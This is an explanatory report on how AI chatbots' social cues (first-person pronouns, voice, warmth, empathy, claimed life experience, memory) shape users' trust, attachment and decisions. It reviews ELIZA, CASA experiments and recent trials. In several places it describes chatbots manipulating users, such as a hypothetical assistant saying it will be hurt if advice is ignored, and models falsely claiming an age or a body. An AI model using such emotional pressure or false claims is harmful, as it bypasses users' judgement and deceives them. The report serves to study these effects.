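# How AI systems can manipulate users through social cues

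## What social cues are and how they can be used to influence people

Social cues are features that people normally take as signs of a person. Conversational AI systems often display them, for example by writing "I", expressing sympathy, or bringing up something the user mentioned last week. People tend to respond socially, by being polite, confiding or growing fond of the system, even when they know it is software. The first well-known case was ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. These social responses can shape what people believe, decide and disclose, and a company can use them to keep people on its product.

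### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It followed a script of keywords, each with its own rules. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method with the sentence "I am very unhappy these days". A foreigner who understood only "I am" could still ask how long the speaker had been very unhappy these days. ELIZA's rules worked in much the same way. They split a sentence at the words they matched, changed "I" to "you", and put the rest after a stock phrase. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead and repeats many of the client's statements as questions.

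An invented exchange, based on the rules of that script, shows how this could draw a person out. A user types "I am unhappy these days", and the program prints "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy". The user replies, "My sister has stopped calling me." The script lists "sister" as a family word, so the program prints "Tell me more about your family". The user types "I need her to forgive me", revealing that there was a quarrel, and the program prints "What would it mean to you if you got her to forgive you". The user explains that they fell out over money after the funeral. That sentence contains no keyword, so the program can reuse an earlier remark it stored and print "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your sister has stopped calling you". The program prints this only because it found no keyword, though the question looks like a shrewd connection.

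Weizenbaum picked the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pose as knowing almost nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge, insight and reasoning they attribute to the other party. The impression can survive some odd replies because people find excuses for them, and it breaks down only when the excuses become too many or contradict one another. He reported that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and concluded that the program showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". He considered this dangerous because people were increasingly making important decisions in response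 to computer output.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the ELIZA program for a long time, asked to try it. She knew that she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

This is weak evidence because it describes one person on one occasion, and Weizenbaum did not report how many users reacted similarly. The 1967 paper also says that first-time users were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When users did step out of it, the replies quickly got worse. So some of what Weizenbaum saw was people following instructions to play a part.

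Weizenbaum's view grew darker with time. In 1976, as Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts, he wrote that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" is too strong a word for the secretary's story. As far as anyone knows, she held no false belief about the program, yet she still wanted privacy. Her reaction suggests that telling people they are talking to a machine may not be enough to stop them responding to it as they would to a person.

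Weizenbaum did not set out to build a companion. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that he meant ELIZA as a platform for research into human-machine conversation and the interpretation and misinterpretation it involves, and that the program's fame hid this purpose. The 1966 paper fits that account, since Weizenbaum ends it by calling for a later version that would reveal its misunderstandings to the user instead of concealing them, as the existing one did.

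Researchers use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's output. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT "seems designed to facilitate" this effect, because the plain meaning of its text encourages users to misunderstand how it works and what it can do. Herbert Lin, a research scholar at Stanford, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing ChatGPT with ELIZA is like comparing a 747 with the Wright brothers' plane. ELIZA's users had to supply nearly all of the apparent personality themselves, whereas a current system can produce much of it unprompted.

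### From a cue to influence

An AI system gives a social cue, such as a friendly sentence, and the user responds socially. Over repeated use, this response may grow into heavier engagement or attachment, and either may then give the system, or the company that runs it, influence over the user's decisions.

In this report, a social cue is any feature of a system's language, voice or behaviour that people normally take as a sign of a person. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. It calls a model that does these things "relationship-seeking".

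A social response to a system means treating it by the rules people use for one another, for instance by thanking it or feeling guilty about closing the chat window. According to the influential "computers are social actors" account, people apply these rules without thinking about it. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and a person can thank a chatbot without doing this. Some people do attribute such traits to AI, however. Kirk and colleagues cite global surveys in which about a third of respondents had at some point felt that an AI seemed conscious.

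Engagement is how long, how often and how much a person uses a system, which a company can measure from its server logs. Users' ratings of how engaging a conversation felt are a different measure, and may not rise and fall with use. Attachment is an emotional tie to the system, which researchers usually have to infer from what users report. Kirk and colleagues' core measure of attachment was how sad participants felt when their conversations ended.

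To influence a person is to change what they believe, decide or disclose, including whether they stay in a conversation they meant to leave. Much influence is harmless. For example, a warm tone may help an anxious patient take in sound medical advice. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but this report uses the term for influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. An assistant that wants a user to stop mixing two medicines can give them a reason by explaining how the medicines interact. If it instead says it will be hurt if the user ignores its advice, it is applying pressure that has nothing to do with the medicines, even though the advice is just as good.

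Evidence for one step in this sequence is not evidence for the next. Weizenbaum's secretary responded socially to ELIZA, but her story doesn't show whether she grew attached to it or changed her mind about anything because of it. People can also type "please" to a chatbot without being attached to it, and readily switch to a cheaper one.

The later steps can also change in different directions, in ways that are hard to predict. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, participants rated relationship-seeking models as more engaging than cold ones by 11 points out of 100 after the first session, but by only 4 points after the twentieth. Over the same month, participants' sadness at the end of conversations increased. Someone who tracked only how much participants enjoyed the warm models would have concluded that the models' influence on them was weakening.

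When a friendly chatbot changes a user's mind, it may have done so with a good argument, and the friendly tone may have added nothing. To show that a social cue caused the change, researchers have to vary the cue, keep the argument the same, and measure what people believe or do afterwards.

### How researchers measure the effects

The strongest studies in this field are randomised trials, in which researchers assign each participant by chance to one version of a system and then compare the groups. Chance assignment matters because people who seek out a warm, talkative chatbot probably differ from those who don't. For example, if a survey taken at a single moment finds that users of companion apps are lonelier than other people, it cannot show whether the apps made them lonely or lonely people sought out the apps.

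Kirk and colleagues built five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model from Meta, ranging from very cold and formal to very warm. They set the model's manner by adjusting its internal activations, so that participants could not easily change it through conversation. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model's behaviour.

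Many results in such trials are differences in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. Papers often write this difference between two average ratings as "percentage points", which can be misread as meaning that 7.4% more people found the relationship-seeking models engaging. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.35 to 9.45, which is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data.

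Whether 7.4 points is a lot depends on how widely people's ratings vary to begin with, and Cohen's *d* takes this into account. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points (an illustrative figure), a gap of 7.4 points would give a *d* of about 0.3. With a standard deviation of 10, *d* would be 0.74. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.3 the two groups overlap heavily. If scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. A company could use an effect of that size to predict how a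 million users would respond on average, but it could predict very little about any one user.

Studies often report an odds ratio for outcomes that either happen or don't. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to say goodbye to their AI, which took some time, and 44% did. Their odds were therefore 44 to 56, or about 0.79. The odds ratio between these participants and a separate group who had talked to the AI only once was 2.02. The second group's odds were thus about half as high, which means roughly 28% said goodbye. The paper describes the result as "twice as likely", but 44% is only about 1.6 times 28%. When an event is common, an odds ratio makes the difference between groups sound larger than it is, so it helps to convert the ratio back into percentages if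 the study gives enough information.

The goodbye result has a second weakness, which is that Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single-conversation study. The gap is consistent with attachment growing over the month, but they acknowledge that it cannot establish that the longer exposure caused the extra goodbyes.

### How many people use AI socially

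The relevant products are companion apps and general-purpose assistants. Companies sell companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or confidants. They sell general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for work, study and everyday questions, but people can also talk to these assistants about personal matters such as a divorce.

Most social use of AI seems to happen on general-purpose assistants. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 participants, who matched the British adult population on census characteristics. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI accounted for 68% and purpose-built companions for 5%. These are probably shares of the social users, since only 33% of all respondents had used AI socially at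 all. If so, fewer than 2% of British adults had used a companion app for company or support. Rules or research confined to companion apps would therefore miss most social use of AI.

Younger people were more likely to use AI socially. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds of social use by 0.98, so the odds were about a third lower for someone twenty years older. Heavy users of AI in general were around eleven times as likely as others to have sought such interactions. All of these figures come from people who had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI. The sample matched the census on characteristics such as age, but respondents may have been more curious about chatbots than the general population, so the true rates at the time may have been somewhat lower.

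Figures for teenagers are much higher. Smithsonian magazine cites a 2025 study, which it does not name, in which 72% of teenagers had interacted with an AI companion at least once and more than half used one regularly. The teenage and adult percentages are not directly comparable, because having tried a companion once is a much looser measure than having used AI for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues also put the combined users of companion services in the hundreds of millions, but that total includes Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot inside a messaging app that people mostly install to talk to their friends.

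These figures don't measure how long a relationship with AI lasts, which may matter more than how many people have ever tried one. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe a shift from one-off transactions with AI towards sustained social engagement, in which the user's preferences change under the influence of the system meant to serve them. That possibility is most immediate for the 4% of adults who turned to AI for company or support every day, about eighty people in a sample of 2,028.

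## The cues AI systems give and what each one changes

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that parties make them anxious and asks how it deals with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replies that it understands how the user feels, that it has found it helpful "to take some deep breaths", and that it steps outside for a few minutes if things get overwhelming. It then asks what works for the user. This short reply uses "I", expresses sympathy, claims a body and past experience, and shows interest in the user. If the user came away trusting the chatbot more, any of these cues could be responsible, or the sensible advice could be.

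The clearest experiments on single cues concern the word "I" and the use of a voice. Researchers have often varied emotion, empathy and self-disclosure together, which shows the overall effect of a friendly manner but not which of these cues produce it.

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, sort cues into four groups. Perceptual cues are things the user sees, such as an avatar's face. Linguistic cues are choices of wording, such as "I", "maybe" and "please". Behavioural cues are patterns of action, such as adapting to a user's habits. Cognitive cues are signs of thinking, such as self-correction. Any of these can be faint or strong. For example, a designer can suggest eyes with two dots or model an avatar's whole face on a real person. Xiao and colleagues think research has focused too much on the risks of such cues, and that designers should adjust them to a system's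 purpose and abilities.

### "I" and the voice

Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant Siri advised developers to avoid personal pronouns, whereas ChatGPT and Google's early chatbot Bard both used "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested in one experiment whether the pronoun and voice make a difference.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,165 American adults to one of four versions of a mock chatbot. Every participant asked it the same 20 prepared questions, on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and received the same prepared answers. In two versions, each answer opened with "Here's what I found", and in the other two with "Here's what the system found". For each opening, one of the two versions also read the answers aloud in a synthetic female voice.

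After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated the system's overall trustworthiness. They also rated five other qualities, including how human and how aware the system seemed, and these five ratings added up to a human-likeness score out of 25.

The voice raised the human-likeness score by less than one point out of 25, an effect that a small experiment would probably have missed. It also raised accuracy ratings, more for health questions than for medication and careers. It had no detectable effect on overall trustworthiness and did not make participants less inclined to check the answers. The voice versions gave each answer in both text and sound, and this repetition alone might make an answer more convincing.

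Using "I" did not change the human-likeness score or overall trustworthiness, but its effect on accuracy ratings depended on the topic. Participants rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky when the system used "I", but rated answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may have made the medication answers sound like they came from an expert and the career answers sound like someone's opinion, but the experiment did not test either explanation. Nobody predicted these opposite effects, and the experiment compared several outcomes across five topics, so the result needs repeating before designers rely on it. Participants may also have stopped noticing the opening phrase after reading it 20 times, as the researchers point out, whereas the voice ran through the whole answer.

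*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 1,530 American adults. Voice made the system seem more human-like and accurate, while "I" had no general effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system less human-like and less trustworthy than older participants did, but the researchers did not find that the cues' effects differed between generations. The 2024 and 2026 papers share several researchers and the same two manipulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another team would be.

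A system can refer to itself more often, or more personally, than with a single "I" in an opening phrase. *The Role Of Self-Referential Social Cues and Small Talk* (Meywirth, 2026) tested self-referential cues in a chatbot that coached people on changing their health habits. The cues made the coach seem more human, and participants who found it more human trusted it more. The results for "I" were different, perhaps because a list of factual answers gives a system less room to present itself as someone than a coaching conversation does. The link with trust is less certain than the effect on human-likeness, because an experimenter can control which cue people get but not how human they find it. In Cohn and colleagues' 2024 data, people who gave the mock chatbot high human-likeness scores also rated it more trustworthy, yet the voice raised human-likeness without raising overall trustworthiness.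 The two ratings may be correlated simply because some people rate generously on both questions.

The accent of a system's voice can also affect what users do. Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people invested money with systems that spoke in different British accents. People invested more with systems that had a standard southern accent than with those that had regional accents, such as those of Liverpool or Birmingham, but only when the system was paying them good returns.

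### Emotion, empathy and warmth

A chatbot expresses emotion when it writes "I'm so happy for you!" It can show empathy in two ways. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, as in "You seem worried about how she'll react." Affective empathy means sharing the feeling, as in "It makes me sad to hear that." Validation, such as "You had every right to be angry," goes further by endorsing the user's reaction.

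Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth (friendliness), competence (how capable and coherent it was) and empathy. Their analysis covered 115 people, mostly of university age, who had all been told they were dealing with an AI. Each participant discussed one topic with Google's Gemini 2.0 model. The researchers prompted the model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence for 58 participants, and of cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57.

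Every participant had two interactions with each of the nine combinations of levels, for just over 2,000 interactions in total. Participants rated the chatbot after every second interaction, so the results are based on about half as many ratings. The table shows the average change in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, when a quality went from its minimal to its maximal level.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
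|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 | +0.76 |
| Competence | no clear effect | +2.31 | +3.02 | +0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no clear effect | no clear effect | +0.27 |

Warmth and cognitive empathy affected every outcome, including two not shown in the table, which were how frustrating participants found the chatbot and how similar to themselves they thought it was. Competence affected everything except human-likeness. It changed trust almost four times as much as warmth did, which is reassuring, since people ought to lose trust in a chatbot that gives poor answers. But warmth still increased trust somewhat, and it also made the chatbot seem more useful.

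Going from minimal to medium warmth raised human-likeness by about one point, while going from medium to maximal added only 0.3, which was not statistically significant. A company could therefore get most of the effect from a moderately friendly chatbot, and toning down only the most effusive ones might change little.

The topic also mattered. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot as more human-like (4.09 on average) than those who discussed biology or American history (3.32). They also felt closer to it, but they did not trust it more or find it more useful.

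This pattern fits a distinction in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) between attributing experience to AI, such as emotions and consciousness, and attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. A person can credit a chatbot with good reasoning without thinking it feels anything, so a cue that makes a system seem more human doesn't necessarily make its answers seem more reliable.

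Kadambi and colleagues' experiment does not isolate single cues, however. A prompt that asks for more warmth can change word choice, length, punctuation and the number of questions at once. Changing one of the four qualities could also affect ratings of another. Chatbots with maximal competence were rated 0.86 points warmer than those with minimal competence. The instruction to share the user's feelings raised ratings of cognitive empathy by 0.46 points, compared with 0.31 for the instruction meant to raise them. The separate results for cognitive and affective empathy therefore call for some caution.

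Validation is especially hard to isolate because it usually changes the content of a reply along with its tone. If a user has quarrelled with a colleague, telling them "You had every right to be angry" comforts them and also takes their side. An experiment on validation would have to compare chatbots that judge the quarrel the same way and differ only in how they express that judgment.

### Claims of a life, small talk and humour

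Some systems claim to have a body or a past. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) collects pairs of replies where users preferred one to the other. Asked "how old are you?", one model answered "i am 30 years old", but the user preferred another model's reply that it was an AI with no physical form. Asked about legalising cannabis, a third model claimed to be "feeling nostalgic", but the user preferred a reply that discussed the law.

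These pairs are examples rather than experiments, since the replies came from different models and differed in many ways. They also show a difficulty specific to this cue, which is that a user who dislikes a chatbot's claim to be 30 may object only because the claim is false, not because the chatbot seems human-like. In a separate comparison by Cheng and colleagues, one participant disliked the AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things".

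Self-disclosure means revealing something personal, as when a chatbot writes, "I used to be shy about my writing too." Between people, one disclosure often invites another, so a chatbot's disclosure could affect what users reveal about themselves. Humour can make a system seem to have a personality, as when a budgeting assistant writes, "Your coffee spending has its own postcode." Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial included both cues only as parts of a single relationship-seeking manner, so it cannot show the effect of either alone. Meywirth's experiment varied small talk separately from self-referential cues, and some of the effects were unwelcome, as described below.

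### Names, faces and memory

A company can introduce its chatbot with "Hi, I'm Maya" and a portrait. In an experiment described by Cohn and colleagues in their 2024 paper, people "drove" an autonomous vehicle that either had no voice of its own or was called Iris and spoke in recorded human speech. They trusted Iris more and found it more human-like. Because Iris had both a name and a voice, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Cohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people trust a computer more when its face is more human-like.

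A name may encourage users to treat a system socially, and users who already do so may be more likely to use the name. In reviews of Amazon's Echo speaker, users who treated the device as a friend or family member were more likely to call it "Alexa" or "she" than "Echo" or "it". Amazon had given the device a name and a female voice, but many users still chose to write "it".

An AI system shows memory when it asks, "How did your sister's interview go?" When a friend asks this, people take it as a sign that the friend cares. Xiao and colleagues class adaptation to a user as a behavioural cue and argue that timely, adaptive behaviour makes people more likely to see emotion or social presence in a system.

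Memory also makes a system more useful, which makes its effect as a social cue harder to test. A user who doesn't have to explain a nut allergy again will get better recipes, and may prefer the system for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, researchers could give two groups chatbots that store the same facts. Both chatbots would leave out the nuts, but only one would say, "I remembered your allergy." Any difference between the groups would then come from that statement.

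### Measuring human-like language

Experiments with hand-written replies can test only a few phrases at a time, so researchers need automatic scoring to study thousands of texts. Two measures from Stanford University score texts using a language model's predictions about pronouns.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measure how far a text describes a thing as if it were a person. Their method takes a sentence that mentions a system, blanks out the mention, and asks a language model trained to fill gaps which pronouns would fit. The score is:

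*A* = log (probability of human pronouns / probability of non-human pronouns)

One sentence in their data describes a scheduling program. When a job arrives, "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it". With "the system" blanked out, the word "decide" makes a person a plausible subject. If the model gave human pronouns such as "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.30 and non-human ones such as "it" 0.10 (illustrative figures), the ratio would be 3, and *A*, its natural logarithm, would be about 1.1. A score of 0 means that both are equally likely, and a negative score means that the sentence presents the system as a thing.

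Most technical writing scores well below zero. The average was −3.28 in a random sample of sentences from research papers and news headlines, which means non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones. But scores in research abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023, and were highest in work on language and language models. News headlines scored higher than the abstracts, so readers may see AI described in human-like terms before they talk to a chatbot.

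AnthroScore is less suited to what a chatbot itself writes. "Happy to help!" contains no mention of a system to blank out. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky therefore designed HumT, short for "human-like tone", which scores any piece of text by asking who is likely to have said it. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and use GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to calculate how probable each result is:

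HumT = log ((probability with "He said" + probability with "She said") / probability with "It said")

Suppose that, for the text "Hello!", GPT-2 gave "He said Hello!" a probability of 9 in a billion, "She said Hello!" 6 in a billion and "It said Hello!" 10 in a billion. The combined probability for "he" and "she" would be 1.5 times the probability for "it", so the score would be log 1.5, or about 0.41. A line of program code would tend to score below zero, because GPT-2's training text rarely shows people speaking in code. Among the real outputs that Cheng and colleagues scored, "You can call me Claude" scored above zero and the start of a short program scored below zero.

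To check the HumT measure, four students who knew the project judged whether texts seemed to come from a human-like source. They mostly agreed, and HumT scores were higher for the texts they judged human-like. The method uses only the first 300 characters of a text, where pleasantries such as "Happy to help!" often appear, so a long answer with a chatty opening may get a high score even if the rest is impersonal.

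Cheng and colleagues also found that replies with a more human-like tone tended to sound socially closer to the reader (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) and lower in status (−0.80). They also tended to sound more feminine (0.47) and warmer (0.45). The researchers worry that an eager, deferential and feminine manner reinforces stereotypes about women. They measured these qualities the same way as HumT, by comparing phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said", so some of the correlation may come from the shared method.

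### How often AI systems produce these cues

Ibrahim and colleagues measured which cues four models from 2024 produced in longer conversations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which newer models have since overtaken. They looked for 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states such as feelings, and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

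The researchers began with 120 casual questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They adapted each question to eight situations involving friendship, life coaching, career development or general planning, which gave 960 opening messages. In one, the user first explained that they were burnt out and missed the fun of being young. Another language model then played the user, using each opening message to start a five-turn conversation with each model under test. This produced 4,800 replies per model.

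Three language models judged whether each behaviour was present in each reply, and the researchers recorded a behaviour as present if at least two models found it. They counted first-person pronouns directly. The models agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with one another.

The four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most frequent category, followed by first-person pronouns. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's replies. The models gave more cues in conversations about friendship and life coaching than in those about careers and planning. Kadambi and colleagues found that people see a chatbot as more human when they discuss personal matters with it, so the cues may be most frequent when users are most receptive to them. The researchers wrote the opening questions to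 draw out the cues, so the percentages do not measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came in the second to fifth turns. Safety tests that examine only a model's first reply will therefore miss many of them. This does not prove that models grow more human-like as a conversation goes on, because a behaviour that was equally likely in every turn, and appeared in fewer than about half of all replies, would also usually first appear after the first turn. Ibrahim and colleagues found better evidence of a build-up by comparing successive turns. After a reply that contained one of the behaviours, the next replies were more likely to contain others. Even that could partly reflect the subject, since sympathy is a natural response throughout a conversation about loneliness.

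The researchers also checked their measure with 1,101 people, who each talked to either a highly or a minimally human-like system. People's impressions matched the automated results, which supports using the 14 behaviours as a group to predict how human a system will seem. The two systems differed in many behaviours at once, so the comparison cannot be used to rank the behaviours by their effect.

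### When human-like cues backfire

Human-like cues can also put people off. Xiao and colleagues explain that the cues raise users' expectations, and when a system is less capable than it looks or sounds, the mismatch causes discomfort and can lead users to reject it. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori made a related argument that robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. He called this dip in comfort the "uncanny valley".

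By the same reasoning, failures should make users angrier if a system has presented itself as a person. A customer with a missing order might tolerate an error message from a web form, but has more reason to feel insulted if a chatbot named "Maya" says she completely understands and then asks for the order number a third time.

Meywirth found signs of a mismatch in text alone. Self-referential cues made the health coach seem more human, but combining them with small talk could have adverse effects, which she interprets as a possible uncanny valley. If so, adding up the benefits of each cue will not predict how people react to a chatbot that uses them all.

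Kadambi and colleagues similarly suggest that high friendliness without competence made their chatbot seem less human, but their statistics give this little support. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, and they found no significant sign that this effect depended on the chatbot's competence.

Larger datasets suggest that people often prefer replies with fewer social cues. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky calculated HumT scores for more than 400,000 examples, many from collections in which people had chosen between two replies to the same prompt. The preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, but even there it was only about 4%. Preferences did not differ detectably by age, gender or race. In greetings, people seemed to prefer a more human-like tone, but that difference was not statistically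 significant.

The preference may reflect how informative the replies are and have little to do with tone. A reply that opens with two sentences of pleasantries has less room for information. Among the mathematics answers in one standard set of tests, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so someone who chose only correct answers would appear to dislike the word "I".

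Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study, by contrast, rated warm models as more engaging than cold ones. The two findings are compatible because a person can enjoy talking to a friendly model and still choose the plainer of two answers about how to install a server.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human and asked people to compare its replies with the original model's. People preferred the less human-sounding replies for 40% of the prompts and the original replies for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of those who chose the original replies called them "friendly" and "engaging", while others complained that the original model was "too friendly".

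## Why people respond socially to a machine they know is a machine

People who thank a chatbot usually know that it is software. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University studied this kind of behavior with desktop computers. They took a published finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) draws on thirty-five studies, some of them about television and film, and concludes that people respond to media as they do to real people and places. Researchers call the claim about computers CASA, short for "computers are social actors".

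### The founding experiments

When a friend cooks dinner and asks how it was, most people give a kinder answer than they would if someone else asked them the next day. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people also give kinder answers to a computer that asks about its own performance. They ran two studies of 30 people, one with a text-only computer and one with a computer that spoke.

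In the text study, the computer taught each participant 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. Participants said how much they already knew about each fact and believed that the computer used these answers to choose what came next, but everyone got the same facts in the same order. The computer then set a 12-question test and told every participant they had got eight answers right. While going through the answers, it praised its own teaching with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well".

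Finally, participants rated the computer on about twenty adjectives, including "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". A third did this on the computer that had taught them, a third on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper. The researchers had deliberately left out most of the cues that today's chatbots give. The computer had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never used the participant's name.

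Participants rated the computer more favorably when they answered on that same computer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the original averages as 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. The reported statistics imply a Cohen's *d* of about 1.6, which is very large. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from person to person, as they would if participants were giving the polite answer instead of their own. People who answered on paper were also franker than those who answered on the same computer. The voice study produced the same pattern, and Reeves and Nass note that the voice made people no more polite than text had.

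Afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change a rating to be polite to a computer. They had good reason to think so, since they all used computers daily and many wrote their own programs.

However, each group had only ten people, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size. Accounts also differ on basic details. Reeves and Nass write that the first experiment had 22 participants and that the paper questionnaire was used in a second experiment.

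People also seem to return favours to computers. The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013) describes an experiment by Nass and Youngme Moon in which a computer gave participants either helpful or poor search results, then asked them to help it match a colour palette to human perception. Those who had received helpful results spent much more time on the task. A good mood could explain this, because someone who has just had an easy time may be readier to do a dull job for anyone. But American participants did more for the computer that had helped them than for a different one. Japanese participants also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand, so whether people credit a favour to the individual computer or to its brand may depend on culture.

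In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested whether a social tie to a computer could change people's decisions. Fifty-six students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight, a compass and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then saw a computer's ranking, exchanged typed comments with the computer about every item, and ranked the items again. The computer produced its ranking by rearranging the student's in a fixed way, for example by moving the second item to fifth place, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement.

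The researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the rest that they were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Within each group, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that their evaluation would depend only on their own work.

The students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team. They thought its information was better and friendlier, although it was identical for everyone, and they moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The reported statistics imply a *d* of about 0.9 for this last difference. The team name had no detectable effect on any outcome.

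A shared evaluation gives a student a practical reason to take the computer's ranking seriously, so it isn't a purely social cue. The team name was a purely social cue, and it had no effect. Nass and colleagues suggest that a name might also fail between people if nothing else connects them. Self-interest explains less well why students who shared an evaluation with the computer found the same information friendlier, but that was the weakest effect of sharing one.

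### Mindlessness

In 2000, Nass and Moon reviewed these and similar experiments and attributed the results to mindlessness, which means following a familiar routine without noticing the details that make it inappropriate. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, describe these routines as social scripts. People learn them through repeated experience of a situation, such as ordering a beer in a bar. When a computer uses words, takes turns and acts as a tutor, the user follows the script for dealing with a tutor and overlooks the many signs that the computer is not a person.

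The explanation applies to more than politeness. In one of the experiments that Nass and Moon reviewed, people thought a television set presented as a specialist had better programmes than a generalist set. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes another, in which people thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects.

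Reeves and Nass attributed these responses to evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so human brains didn't need to quickly distinguish people from things that only act like them. They illustrate this with a story about the entertainer Shari Lewis, who took her puppet Lamb Chop to a US congressional hearing on television violence. After the puppet gave its opinion, a senator asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" People can overrule such reactions, for example by reminding themselves that a horror film is only a film, but Reeves and Nass argue that this takes effort and is hard to keep up.

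If people respond socially to a machine because they aren't thinking carefully, they should do so less when they are. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment that fits this prediction, in which a computer's flattery affected analytical people less than intuitive people.

Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as the cause of these social responses. They defined it as a thoughtful, sincere belief that an object has human characteristics, and participants in the politeness studies seemed to have no such belief. These participants were experienced computer users who insisted that they had not been polite to the computer, so such a belief is unlikely to have changed their ratings.

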